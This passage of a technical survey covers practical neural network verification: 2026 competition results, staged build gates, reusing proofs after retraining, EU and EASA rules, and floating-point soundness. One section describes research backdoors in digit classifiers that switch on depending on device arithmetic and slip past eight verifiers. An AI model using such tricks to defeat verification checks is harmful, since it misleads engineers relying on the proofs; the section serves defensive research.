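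Settings are harder to copy because the competition lets developers choose parameters for their tools. NNV's developers, for example, tailor the method to each benchmark. A company's engineers would have to find suitable settings themselves, and settings that work well on one query may lead to a timeout on the next. NeuralSAT's developers, who ran it on all kinds of benchmarks without such tuning, say it needs none.

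### What a team without specialists can expect

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple in the competition partly to show what non-experts can achieve without specialised tools or large computers. It ran on a machine without a GPU. Comparing it with NeuralSAT and the winner gives a rough idea of what a team gains from a better method and from expert settings:

| | SuperSimple | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN |
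|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Attack and bound propagation | Complete, without tuning | Complete, with developers' settings |
| Violated | 1,007 | 998 | 1,182 |
| Proved | 544 | 1,639 | 1,982 |
| Decided, of 3,373 | 1,551 (46%) | 2,637 (78%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | 14 | 94 | 1 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. A simple tool can therefore give most of the benefit to a team that mainly wants to find weaknesses during development, but not to a team that needs proofs.

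SuperSimple would probably do better than its 46% on an ordinary test set, because some benchmarks leave out the easy queries. On CIFAR-100, for instance, it found all 33 known counterexamples but did not prove robustness for any query.

The average also doesn't show that SuperSimple failed completely on some networks. It is missing from the results for the Collins bearing benchmark because it decided none of the 62 queries. Several other tools found all 17 counterexamples there, so SuperSimple probably failed because it had trouble processing the networks, not because the queries were too hard. Kaulen, who wrote the tool, is an expert, but a non-expert with an unfamiliar network could run into the same problem and take longer to diagnose it.

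NeuralSAT's 78% is a more optimistic estimate for a team with a GPU and a Gurobi licence, but its 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples are a reason to check its answers before using them to block or approve a release.

### Platforms and commercial tools

A platform that wraps several verifiers lets a team postpone its choice of tool or change it later. CAISAR is one such platform, and it also provides a specification language. According to its change log, it added support for nnenum, α,β-CROWN and the testing tool AIMOS in June 2023. Users can also register several configurations of the same verifier and switch between them. DNNV is an older platform, and its *Usage* documents a single command line for Marabou, nnenum and several other verifiers.

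A platform is one more program that can contain errors or slightly change the query, as with strict inequalities. But it also lets the team send an important query to two verifiers and investigate if they disagree, which could catch some wrong proofs.

Companies that already use MATLAB can buy verification functions from its maker. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* works through the ten ACAS Xu properties. The function it uses can only check whether a network always predicts the same class, so engineers have to add layers to the network to express other properties in that form.

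For example, one property requires a score s to stay above −1,500 (MathWorks reverses the sign of the original scores). The added layer has two outputs, 0 and s + 1,500, and the property holds if the second is always larger. Other properties compare one advisory with the best of several alternatives. The added layers then compute a maximum from ReLUs:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

MathWorks reports that the method proved the score property for all 45 networks. A second property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the least likely advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The method proved this property for four networks, found violations in 39 and left two undecided. These are a vendor's results on very small networks, so they do not show how well the product works on camera images.

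Safe Intelligence and Numalis also sell verification products. Safe Intelligence and MathWorks helped pay for the 2026 competition's computing, but none of the three companies entered a tool, so the competition's results can't be used to compare their products with the research tools. Tumlin and colleagues, however, compare NNV with MathWorks' library on the feed-forward and convolutional networks that both handle.

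### Time limits, results and records

Starting a verifier can take longer than answering an easy query. In the competition, startup took between 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 10.9 seconds for ACT, with α,β-CROWN at 5.6 seconds. If the bearing team starts α,β-CROWN separately for each of 200 queries, startup alone takes almost 19 minutes. Processing many queries in one run would avoid most of this delay. NeVer2 has a script that works through a list of queries, and the competition organisers are considering a batch mode for future years.

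A time limit in seconds can make a build unreliable. If a query usually takes 58 seconds and the limit is 60, it may finish one night and time out the next because the server is busy. MathWorks' example limits the number of rounds of splitting to 150, so a slower machine takes longer but should reach the same answer. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, removes another source of variation. With either kind of limit, the verifier still wastes time on queries that won't finish within it. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, by Kaulen, König and Hoos, addresses this by stopping some runs early.

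The build script then has to turn the verifier's output into a pass or a fail. Tools use different words for the same result. NNV's examples print "SAFE", the MathWorks tool prints "verified", and the competition tools report "unsat". A crash, an unsupported operator or a missing licence must not count as a pass just because the tool found no counterexample.

Before a violation stops the build, the script should run the network on the counterexample, because the counterexample may be invalid. A last-minute bug in the code that wrote out Agate's counterexamples made them invalid, and the tool ended with 955 incorrect or missing results. The competition organisers check every counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. They require the input to lie exactly within the permitted range, but if the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001,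 they record the case separately, because small rounding differences could explain it.

Proofs need a different safeguard, such as testing the verifier on queries with known answers whenever a team installs or updates it. The team could use the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which consists of 100 artificial queries, 50 with a counterexample and 50 without. Tumlin and colleagues already do something similar for NNV, running automated tests on established benchmarks after every change to its code. A failed test would expose a broken installation, though a verifier that passes them all may still be unsound.

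Finally, the team has to archive enough information to repeat the check:

- the exact ONNX file and property file;
- the versions of the verifier, its solvers, ONNX and VNN-LIB;
- the settings, seed, time limit and hardware;
- the result, the running time and any counterexample.

Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes leave out the ONNX or VNN-LIB version, although the meaning of a query depends on both. An aviation company would need to record both versions anyway to cite the result as evidence.

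### An illustration of a build gate

Complete verification is too slow to run after every change, so a team could divide the checks into stages. The following plan is an illustration for the bearing team's 200 queries, not a documented industrial practice:

| When | What runs | Longest time on one machine | What stops the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every change | Comparison of PyTorch and ONNX outputs, earlier counterexamples, a short PGD attack | 5 minutes | A difference in the outputs, or a confirmed violation of a critical property |
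| Every night | Bound propagation, then branch and bound for up to 60 seconds per query | 3 hours 20 minutes | A confirmed violation of a critical property, or a clear fall in the number of proofs |
| Before a release | Branch and bound for up to 4 hours on each remaining query, and a second verifier for critical properties | 80 hours if 20 queries remain, plus the second verifier | Any critical property without a proof |

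The closest documented precedent is Airbus's procedure for its stress networks. It runs the same kinds of check in the same order, but Airbus used it to analyse research prototypes and did not describe it as part of an automated build.

Most changes to a product do not alter the network, so the build can compare the current ONNX file, property, verifier and settings with the archived ones and skip verification if all are identical.

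The team also has to decide which properties are critical. A gate that allowed no violations would have rejected Airbus's early stress networks and Elbit's wildfire detector. For ordinary local robustness queries, it is more realistic to require that a new version do no worse than the last release. A zero-violation rule suits a small set of requirements that engineers have reviewed individually, such as the limit of 100 hours under strong vibration.

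An undecided query should not stop the daily builds, because the developer who made the change may be unable to fix it. Before a release, somebody has to review every undecided critical property and find more computing time, narrow the property or support it with other evidence. The workload depends heavily on how often the team retrains, since all 200 queries have to go through the nightly stage again after each retraining unless the verifier can reuse earlier proofs.

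## Verifying again after the model is updated

A proof about a neural network applies only to the exact weights that the verifier analysed. When Elbit retrains its wildfire detector, for instance, the existing proofs do not cover the new version. The safe option is to run every query again, which would take roughly another 6,200 GPU-hours for Elbit's blur property. Researchers have developed several ways to reuse part of the earlier work, but most of them depend on the new weights being close to the old ones.

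### Which changes void a proof

The toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, satisfies the property y ≤ 1.5. If an update raises the first neuron's output weight from 1 to 1.6, the input x = 1 gives y = 1.6, which violates the property. If the update raises the weight only to 1.1, the property still holds, but the old proof doesn't establish this because its calculations used a weight of 1.

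How much a team can reuse depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Effect on the network | What may be reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a new random start | Every weight takes an unrelated value | The property files, and old counterexamples as tests |
| Fine-tuning | Training continues from the old weights, sometimes only in the last layer | The way the verifier split the problem |
| Quantisation | Every weight moves to a nearby value in a coarser number format | The splits, and limits on how far the outputs moved |
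| Pruning | Some weights become zero, or whole neurons disappear | The same, though some methods need all neurons to remain |
| Repair | Weights move to remove known counterexamples | The splits for properties that already held |
| New sensor | The network may stay the same, but its inputs change | Proofs whose input range contains the new range |

A new sensor can invalidate a proof even if the detector is not retrained. The old proofs still apply if the same blur function describes the new sensor and its blur parameter lies within the range that Elbit has already verified. A sensor with a different blur function would need a new imitation network in front of the detector, which would change the combined network that the verifier analyses.

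### Starting from the old search tree

Branch and bound spends part of its time on attempts that fail. With interval limits, the verifier first tried the toy network's whole range, failed, split it at x = 0 and proved both halves. Suppose fine-tuning then produces

y = 1.1·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A fresh run would get an upper limit of 2.1 for the whole range, which is too high to prove the property, and would split at zero again. A run that starts from the old split skips that first calculation. It gets upper limits of 1 and 1.1 for the two halves, so it proves the property in two calculations instead of three.

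A larger update can make the old split insufficient. Take

y = 1.1·ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.45 − x).

The second neuron now switches off at x = 0.45 instead of 0, so it is unstable in the right half:

| Range of x | 1.1·ReLU(x) | ReLU(0.45 − x) | Upper limit on y | "y is at most 1.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0.45 to 1.45 | 1.45 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.45 | 1.55 | undecided |
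| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.45 | 1 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.55 to 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | proved |

The verifier has to split the right half once more. Reuse still saves one calculation, with four instead of five.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, apply this idea to larger networks with a tool called IVAN. It also removes splits that did little good the first time:

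1. IVAN verifies the old network and saves the tree of splits, along with the lower limit on the margin in each case.
2. It scores every split. If a case with limit L became two cases with limits L₁ and L₂, the score is the smaller of L₁ − L and L₂ − L.
3. It deletes each split whose score does not exceed a threshold θ. In its place it keeps the later splits from one of the two cases, the one whose limit changed least.
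4. It computes bounds for the new network on the cases at the ends of the shortened tree.
5. If a case remains undecided, it splits further. To choose a neuron, it uses a weighted average of the verifier's usual score and the neuron's average score in the old proof, minus θ.

In a small example from the paper, a fresh run takes nine bound calculations, compared with five when starting from the leaves of the old tree and three when starting from the shortened tree.

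Reusing a tree this way does not weaken the guarantee, because the end cases of any such tree together cover the whole input range and IVAN bounds each of them using the new weights. An unsuitable tree wastes time but cannot cause a false proof. The team has to save the tree, because a "proved" result alone contains nothing to reuse.

### How much time IVAN saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers after rounding their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. In a separate stress test, they randomly changed every weight by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than the same kind of verifier starting from scratch. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower.

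| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

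The speedup shrinks as the update grows, and with a 10% update, verifying from scratch would have been faster for four of the five networks. On ACAS Xu, where the verifier splits the input range instead of the neurons, IVAN was 9.5 times faster after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times faster after 8-bit rounding.

Most of the time saved comes from hard queries. IVAN cut one query on the fully connected digit network from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 by reducing its tree from 345 cases to 28. Another 83 queries on the same network gained little or nothing, but they took only 16 seconds in total.

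These figures do not show that IVAN is faster than the best current verifiers. For the image classifiers, the comparison tool computed its bounds with a linear programming solver on CPUs. GPU-based verifiers such as Beta-CROWN are much faster, so verifying the updated network from scratch with one of them may still take less time than using IVAN. IVAN's method works with any branch-and-bound verifier, so it should speed up these tools too, but by how much is unknown.

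### Looking for violations first

An update can break a property that used to hold, and a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that uses the tree from the old run to decide where to look first. Olive prioritises cases whose lower limit was poor in that run and cases that the verifier had already split many times. Bounds are tighter after many splits, so an apparent violation there is less likely to be a false alarm. One version of Olive always follows this order, while a more balanced version also tries less suspicious cases because the old tree may be misleading.

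Zhang and colleagues ran 1,445 queries on 15 updated networks, made by pruning or quantising five originals. Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN on 14 of the 15. On a small digit classifier with 12% of its weights pruned, Olive's balanced version was 36 times faster than a fresh run, compared with 2.3 times for IVAN. Olive's advantage comes from queries where the property is violated. If the property holds, Olive has to check every end case, as IVAN does, and takes about as long.

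The queries favoured reuse because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the radius for each image until the original proof needed splitting into many cases, usually between 100 and 500. In an ordinary test set, bound propagation settles many images without splitting, and reusing an old tree saves no work on those.

They also pruned two CIFAR-10 networks more heavily to find out when reuse stops helping. These are the speedups of Olive's balanced version over a fresh run:

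| Weights removed | Standard network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| 1% | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| 3% | 2.71 | 2.85 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

When the share of changed weights rose from 3% to 7%, reusing the old tree went from almost three times faster to about 8 or 14 times slower. At 12%, it was up to 50 times slower. Reuse still sped up verification of the digit classifiers at 12%, so the share of changed weights alone does not predict whether an old tree will help. Zhang and colleagues leave finding a systematic way to predict this to future work.

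Until such a method exists, a team could start a fresh run alongside the reused one and stop both when either finishes. This would take at most twice the computation of a fresh run, which is much better than a fiftyfold slowdown.

These methods probably won't help after a full retraining if the tree consists of neuron splits. Neuron 17 may respond to something entirely different in the retrained network, so reusing an old split on it is arbitrary. Splits of the input range keep their meaning, because "vibration above 0.5" describes the same situations for any version of a bearing monitor. Networks with few inputs may therefore still benefit somewhat after retraining, although neither IVAN nor Olive was tested on that case.

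### When neurons disappear

IVAN and Olive require the old and new networks to have the same structure. Pruning that deletes whole neurons breaks this condition, so the old tree may split on neurons that no longer exist. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses smaller pieces of the proof instead. For each case that the solver has ruled out, the method finds a minimal set of neuron states sufficient to rule it out.

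In the toy network, "the first neuron is off" is such a set. If that neuron is off, y equals ReLU(−x), which is at most 1, so y cannot exceed 1.5 whether the second neuron is on or off. After an update, the solver checks whether this condition still rules out a violation. If so, it can skip every case in which the first neuron is off. Raising that neuron's output weight to 1.1 does not change the bound, because the weight multiplies zero.

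Li and Li report substantial speedups on ACAS Xu and digit networks after both quantisation and pruning. They measured these speedups with a solver they built for the purpose, so the results show how much reuse helps that solver, but not how the solver compares with leading tools.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a related method to violated properties. The solver first returns to the case that contained the old counterexample and looks for a new one nearby. If there is none, it moves on to the cases it previously ruled out.

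Some newer work reuses results between queries on a single network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of neuron states that a previous query ruled out, and De Palma and Urban use IVAN's saved cases to compute explanations faster. This helps a team with many similar queries, but if the weights change, the solver has to check the stored combinations again.

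### Proof transfer

Proof transfer, which Ugare, Singh and Misailovic introduced in 2022, reuses a set of intermediate values instead of a search tree. Any values inside this set, called a template, lead to an acceptable output. To verify an updated network, the tool checks that values in the template still lead to an acceptable output, and then only needs to show that the inputs produce values inside it.

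In the toy network, a and b are the outputs of the two ReLUs, and a useful template contains all non-negative values of a and b with a + b at most 1. The update changed the network's output from a + b to 1.1a + b, which is at most 1.1 inside the template, so the template still works. The update did not change how a and b are calculated, so the earlier proof that they stay inside the template also remains valid.

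One template can serve many queries, such as changes to a small patch at different positions in the same image. According to Ugare and colleagues, the method works only with incomplete verifiers and only for patches, geometric changes such as rotation, and changes to a limited number of pixels. They developed IVAN partly to support complete verifiers and other properties.

### Bounding the difference between two versions

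Differential verification puts a limit on how far the new network's output can move from the old one's. Analysing the two networks separately gives a loose limit because it ignores the fact that both receive the same x. With interval limits, the old toy network's output lies between 0 and 2 and the updated one's between 0 and 2.1, so the separate analysis can only show that the difference is between −2 and 2.1.

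Differential methods follow the difference itself through the layers. Let d be the difference between a neuron's value in the new network and in the old one, and v its value in the new network. A weighted connection turns d into

(old weight) · d + (new weight − old weight) · v,

plus any change in the constant term. ReLU never enlarges a difference. In the toy network, both versions compute the same values up to the last layer, so d is zero there. The last layer adds 0.1·ReLU(x), and the outputs therefore differ by between 0 and 0.1.

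This limit on the change in output can extend an old proof to the updated network. The split at zero showed that the old output is at most 1, so the new output is at most 1.1. That is still below the allowed maximum of 1.5, but the margin has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.4. After five updates of this size, the margin would be gone, and the team would have to verify the property directly again. An error in the original proof would also carry over to every later version that relies on it.

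ReluDiff introduced differential verification for neural networks in 2020, and NeuroDiff improved it later that year. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, replaced their symbolic intervals with zonotopes, the representation that PyRAT also uses. Their tool VeryDiff tracks one zonotope for each network and another for the difference, and splits the input range if the bounds are too loose. They compared original networks with pruned ones, some of which had been through further training:

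| Networks and requirement | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, outputs within a fixed distance | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Digit classifiers, outputs within a fixed distance | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle classifiers for CERN, same class where the original is confident | 77 | 18 | 325 |

Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time in that comparison on one preparatory step. α,β-CROWN also found 110 counterexamples, digits for which the two networks differed too much, while VeryDiff found 62. A team that suspects an update has caused a fault should therefore run an attack as well.

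The most natural requirement for a classifier, that both versions always choose the same class, does not benefit from this method. The old network may prefer one class by a margin of only 0.01, and then even a tiny difference can reverse the choice. VeryDiff therefore also accepts a weaker requirement, in which the classes must agree only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. Under the usual formula for confidence, the leading class is then ahead of every other class by at least

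ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.2, so an update that changes the gap between two scores by less than 2.2 cannot reverse the choice. The particle classifiers in the table had to meet this requirement over fairly large input ranges instead of small regions around test images. But the requirement leaves out inputs on which the old network was unsure, and it relies on the old network's confidence being meaningful.

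Equivalence is a good requirement for compression, where the new network is supposed to behave like the old one, but not for repair or Elbit's retraining, which are meant to change the network's behaviour on the inputs that failed. An equivalent network also has the old one's faults. As with IVAN, the gain may be smaller when the weights differ more.

Researchers have since applied the same principle to two inputs to a single network, to show that similar inputs anywhere in a range give similar outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's representation to this problem. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues split on the difference between a neuron's two values and solved more of their 817 queries than methods that split on individual neurons. Both methods could help companies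 that need guarantees beyond their test images, though neither is designed for comparing versions.

### Calculating in advance how far weights may move

A verifier can also calculate a tolerance for the weights before anyone changes them. Ugare and colleagues give a formula for updates that affect only the last layer, as some fine-tuning does. An old search tree still proves the property if

√(sum of the squared weight changes) ≤ m / (‖c‖ · η).

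Here m is the smallest margin proved in the old tree, c lists the coefficients used to combine the outputs in the property, and η is the largest possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer.

For the toy network, m is 0.5 and the other two numbers are both 1, so the changes can have a combined size of up to 0.5. The two output weights could change from 1 and 1 to 1.3 and 1.4, since √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The new output would be at most 1.4, which satisfies the property. Checking an update against this tolerance takes one subtraction per weight and no verifier.

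The tolerance shrinks quickly as a layer gets wider. If 256 neurons can all output 1 at once, η is 16, and the same margin allows a combined change of about 0.03, or about 0.002 per weight if the change is spread evenly. Ugare and colleagues leave tolerances for changes throughout the network to future work.

ModelStar, a part of the verifier NNV, instead lets weights vary within set limits, much as other methods let pixels vary, so one proof covers every network within those limits. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing one layer's weights at a time by up to a set percentage of their range. A change of 0.2% corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit weights. With changes of up to that size in one of the layers, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images kept a safe classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 remained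 undecided.

ModelStar becomes much slower if the affected layer is wide or if several layers change, and quantisation usually changes all layers. The product may also round its intermediate results as well as its weights, which ModelStar does not yet model.

### What the rules say about changed models

The networks in these experiments are research benchmarks, not products that a company has updated, and Zhang and colleagues present industrial use as a goal for future work. Regulation could give companies a reason to try these methods, since it determines how much evidence they have to renew after a change.

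Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

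Retraining is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes the provider defined in advance and documented in the original assessment. A company that expects to update its network has good reason to describe the planned changes in that assessment, along with the checks each new version must pass. One of these checks could be to verify a fixed set of properties.

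In European aviation, a change to an approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the characteristics that matter for airworthiness, and major otherwise. Major changes require a fuller approval process. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA also expects applicants to keep the network and its data under configuration management, which includes version control and the ability to reproduce earlier results.

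Differential verification best fits EASA's objective IMP-06, which concerns converting a trained network for the aircraft's computer without harming its properties. A proven limit on the difference between the trained and converted networks would address this objective directly, as long as the proof covered that computer's arithmetic.

When conventional aircraft software is updated, engineers usually analyse which parts the change affects and verify those parts again. This works because they can trace the effects of a change through the code. In a neural network, changing one weight can affect the output for almost any input, so under a similar analysis everything would need to be verified again. A limit on how much an update can change the outputs would give the applicant grounds for repeating less of the verification, but EASA has not specified how small that change would have to be.

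## Whether a proof holds for the software that ships

A "proved" result can be wrong for the product even if the network's weights never change after verification. The program on the device may compute slightly different outputs from the mathematical network that the verifier analysed, or the verifier may have a bug. Fixing the bug doesn't remove the mismatch with the device, so a company needs a separate safeguard for each problem.

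### How rounding changes the output

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits of each number. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can store are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0.

If it does the subtraction first, it gets the correct answer, 1. In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1.

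A neuron may add up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size (how many inputs the program handles at once). An ONNX file does not fix this order, so the same file can give different outputs on two devices that both work correctly.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that rounding can violate a property even when operations are not reordered. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. Such a small drop rarely matters, but it violates any requirement that a larger input must never lower the output. Elbit's requirement about stronger fires has this form and leaves no margin near the original strength, so rounding alone could violate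 it there.

### Networks built to misbehave once deployed

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity added a backdoor to a digit classifier. A neuron with constant inputs turns the backdoor on or off, depending on how the device does its arithmetic. When the backdoor is on, almost every prediction is wrong.

The simplest of these neurons computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. One backdoored network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly on a 64-bit system and 0.11% on a 32-bit one.

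The outputs of three more networks depend on the order of additions. The one that is hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts that number. If the large number is 2²⁴, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in that order gives 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴ instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this problem. Lemesle and colleagues describe PyRAT's outward rounding as sound for real arithmetic, which guarantees only that its limits contain the exact result, here 512. Adding from left to right involves no rounding in this example, so a verifier that adds in that order computes 512 for both limits and misses the 0.

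The researchers tested eight verifiers on 100 images per network. "Caught" means that the tool certified none of the images as robust:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

The tools in the second row probably caught the harder network by luck, because their limits happened to be wider.

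The team also ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The easy backdoor was active in five environments, the harder backdoor in one, and the hardest in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network with the easy backdoor was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

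These attacks require control over the weights, so they are a bigger concern for a company that buys a network than for one that trains its own. Running the ordinary test set on the real device, with the product's batch size, would reveal a backdoor this crude but might miss one that affects only a few inputs.

### Matching the device's arithmetic, or verifying the C code

Bound propagation is sound for the deployed program if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the device. This requires that the device always add in the same order and that the company know the order. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

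Another option is to translate the network into C and check the code with a general software verifier. These verifiers model floating-point numbers, and C code fixes the order of operations unless the compiler's settings allow reordering. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong.

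The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent helped little. For now, this approach suits individual activation functions better than complete networks.

### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from a simple robustness check. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, an input is robust within distance ε if, for every competing class,

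margin > L · ε.

No such constant exists for the rounded network, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and adds a separate allowance E:

margin > L · ε + E.

E is an upper bound on how far rounding can move the margin for any input within ε of the one being checked. It grows from layer to layer. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format. Before a network ships, engineers can run it in 64-bit arithmetic and use the measurements to reduce E without losing soundness.

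These are the shares of test inputs certified for four of the six networks in the study:

| Network | Assuming exact arithmetic | For 32-bit arithmetic | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

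Allowing for rounding reduces the results only slightly for most of the networks. CIFAR-10 is the exception because its images have large input values compared with the small change being certified, which makes the rounding allowance large relative to L · ε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since a character classifier with the same architecture lost only about one percentage point.

Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution. In its standard 32-bit mode, GPUPoly verified about 90% of the digits but at most 0.02% of the images for the other four image classifiers, because its allowances for rounding were too large to leave useful bounds.

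Murray's certifier currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certifies nothing at 16-bit precision. The networks in the study were specially trained to keep L small. The certifier measures a change to the input by its total (Euclidean) length. For digits, the radius is 0.3, which is less than three brightness steps per pixel if the change is spread evenly.

### Networks that run in 8-bit integers

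Many devices run a network in 8-bit integers (int8) to save memory and power. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so the order of the additions no longer affects the result. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, and a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 such products. The largest layer of VGG16 adds only 25,088 products per neuron.

Rounding happens when the device scales each total back to 8 bits. *No Soundness in the Real World* points to fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions by scaled integers, as a possible route to proofs that hold after deployment, because its rounding error has a known limit. A verifier can treat each rounding step as an unknown error e of at most half a step:

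rounded value = exact value + e.

Suppose an int8 version of the toy network rounds each ReLU output to the nearest 1/127, which introduces an error of up to 1/254. Linear bounds proved that y is at most 1, so the rounded y is at most 1 + 2/254, or about 1.008, and the property "y is at most 1.5" still holds. In a deep network, later layers can enlarge these errors, and every rounded neuron adds another unknown to the query. Encoding the rounding exactly avoids this loss of precision but requires an integer variable for each rounded value, which makes the search harder.

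The 2026 competition does not appear to have included any int8 networks, so its results do not show how well the leading tools handle them. A company that ships an int8 network should verify that network, or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from those of the original network.

### How likely rounding failures are in ordinary networks

Murray searched three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers for failures, meaning altered images that contradicted a robustness certificate. A formally verified program computed the certificates using exact fractions, so neither a bug nor rounding in the certifier could explain a failure. An attack found no failures at the standard radii. Failures existed only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in a product.

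The result changed when Murray altered the weights to increase rounding errors. In the digit classifier, Murray added a large constant in one layer and cancelled it in the next, which lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, the attack refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

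Manino and colleagues took 208 properties that verifiers had reported as violated in ordinary networks and ran the counterexamples on C versions of those networks. For two properties, none of the counterexamples violated the property in C, so about 1% of the reported violations depended on details of the arithmetic. The study did not measure the more dangerous case, in which a proved property fails in C.

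Failures like these are probably rare in ordinary 32-bit networks when the proof leaves some margin. Murray's certifier usually leaves a large margin because it overestimates how sensitive the network is. But a complete verifier can prove a property that holds by only a millionth, and rounding could easily make that property fail.

Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property. If the outputs on the device differ from the ONNX file's by up to 0.00001 on test inputs, engineers could require a margin of 0.001 instead of zero. Other inputs could produce larger differences, but a margin 100 times the measured difference makes an accidental failure unlikely. Int8 networks need a larger margin because their rounding steps are much coarser.

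### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Verifiers also make mistakes about the mathematical network itself. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results and missing counterexamples for each tool in the competition's regular track. The third column gives them as a share of the tool's correct and incorrect answers combined:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing | Share | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
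| Agate | 955 | 79% | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 3.4% | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 4.0% | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0.9% | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 0.6% | 7 in a digit benchmark, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0.4% | An image generation benchmark |
| CORA | 1 | 0.06% | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0.03% | SoundnessBench |

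Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none.

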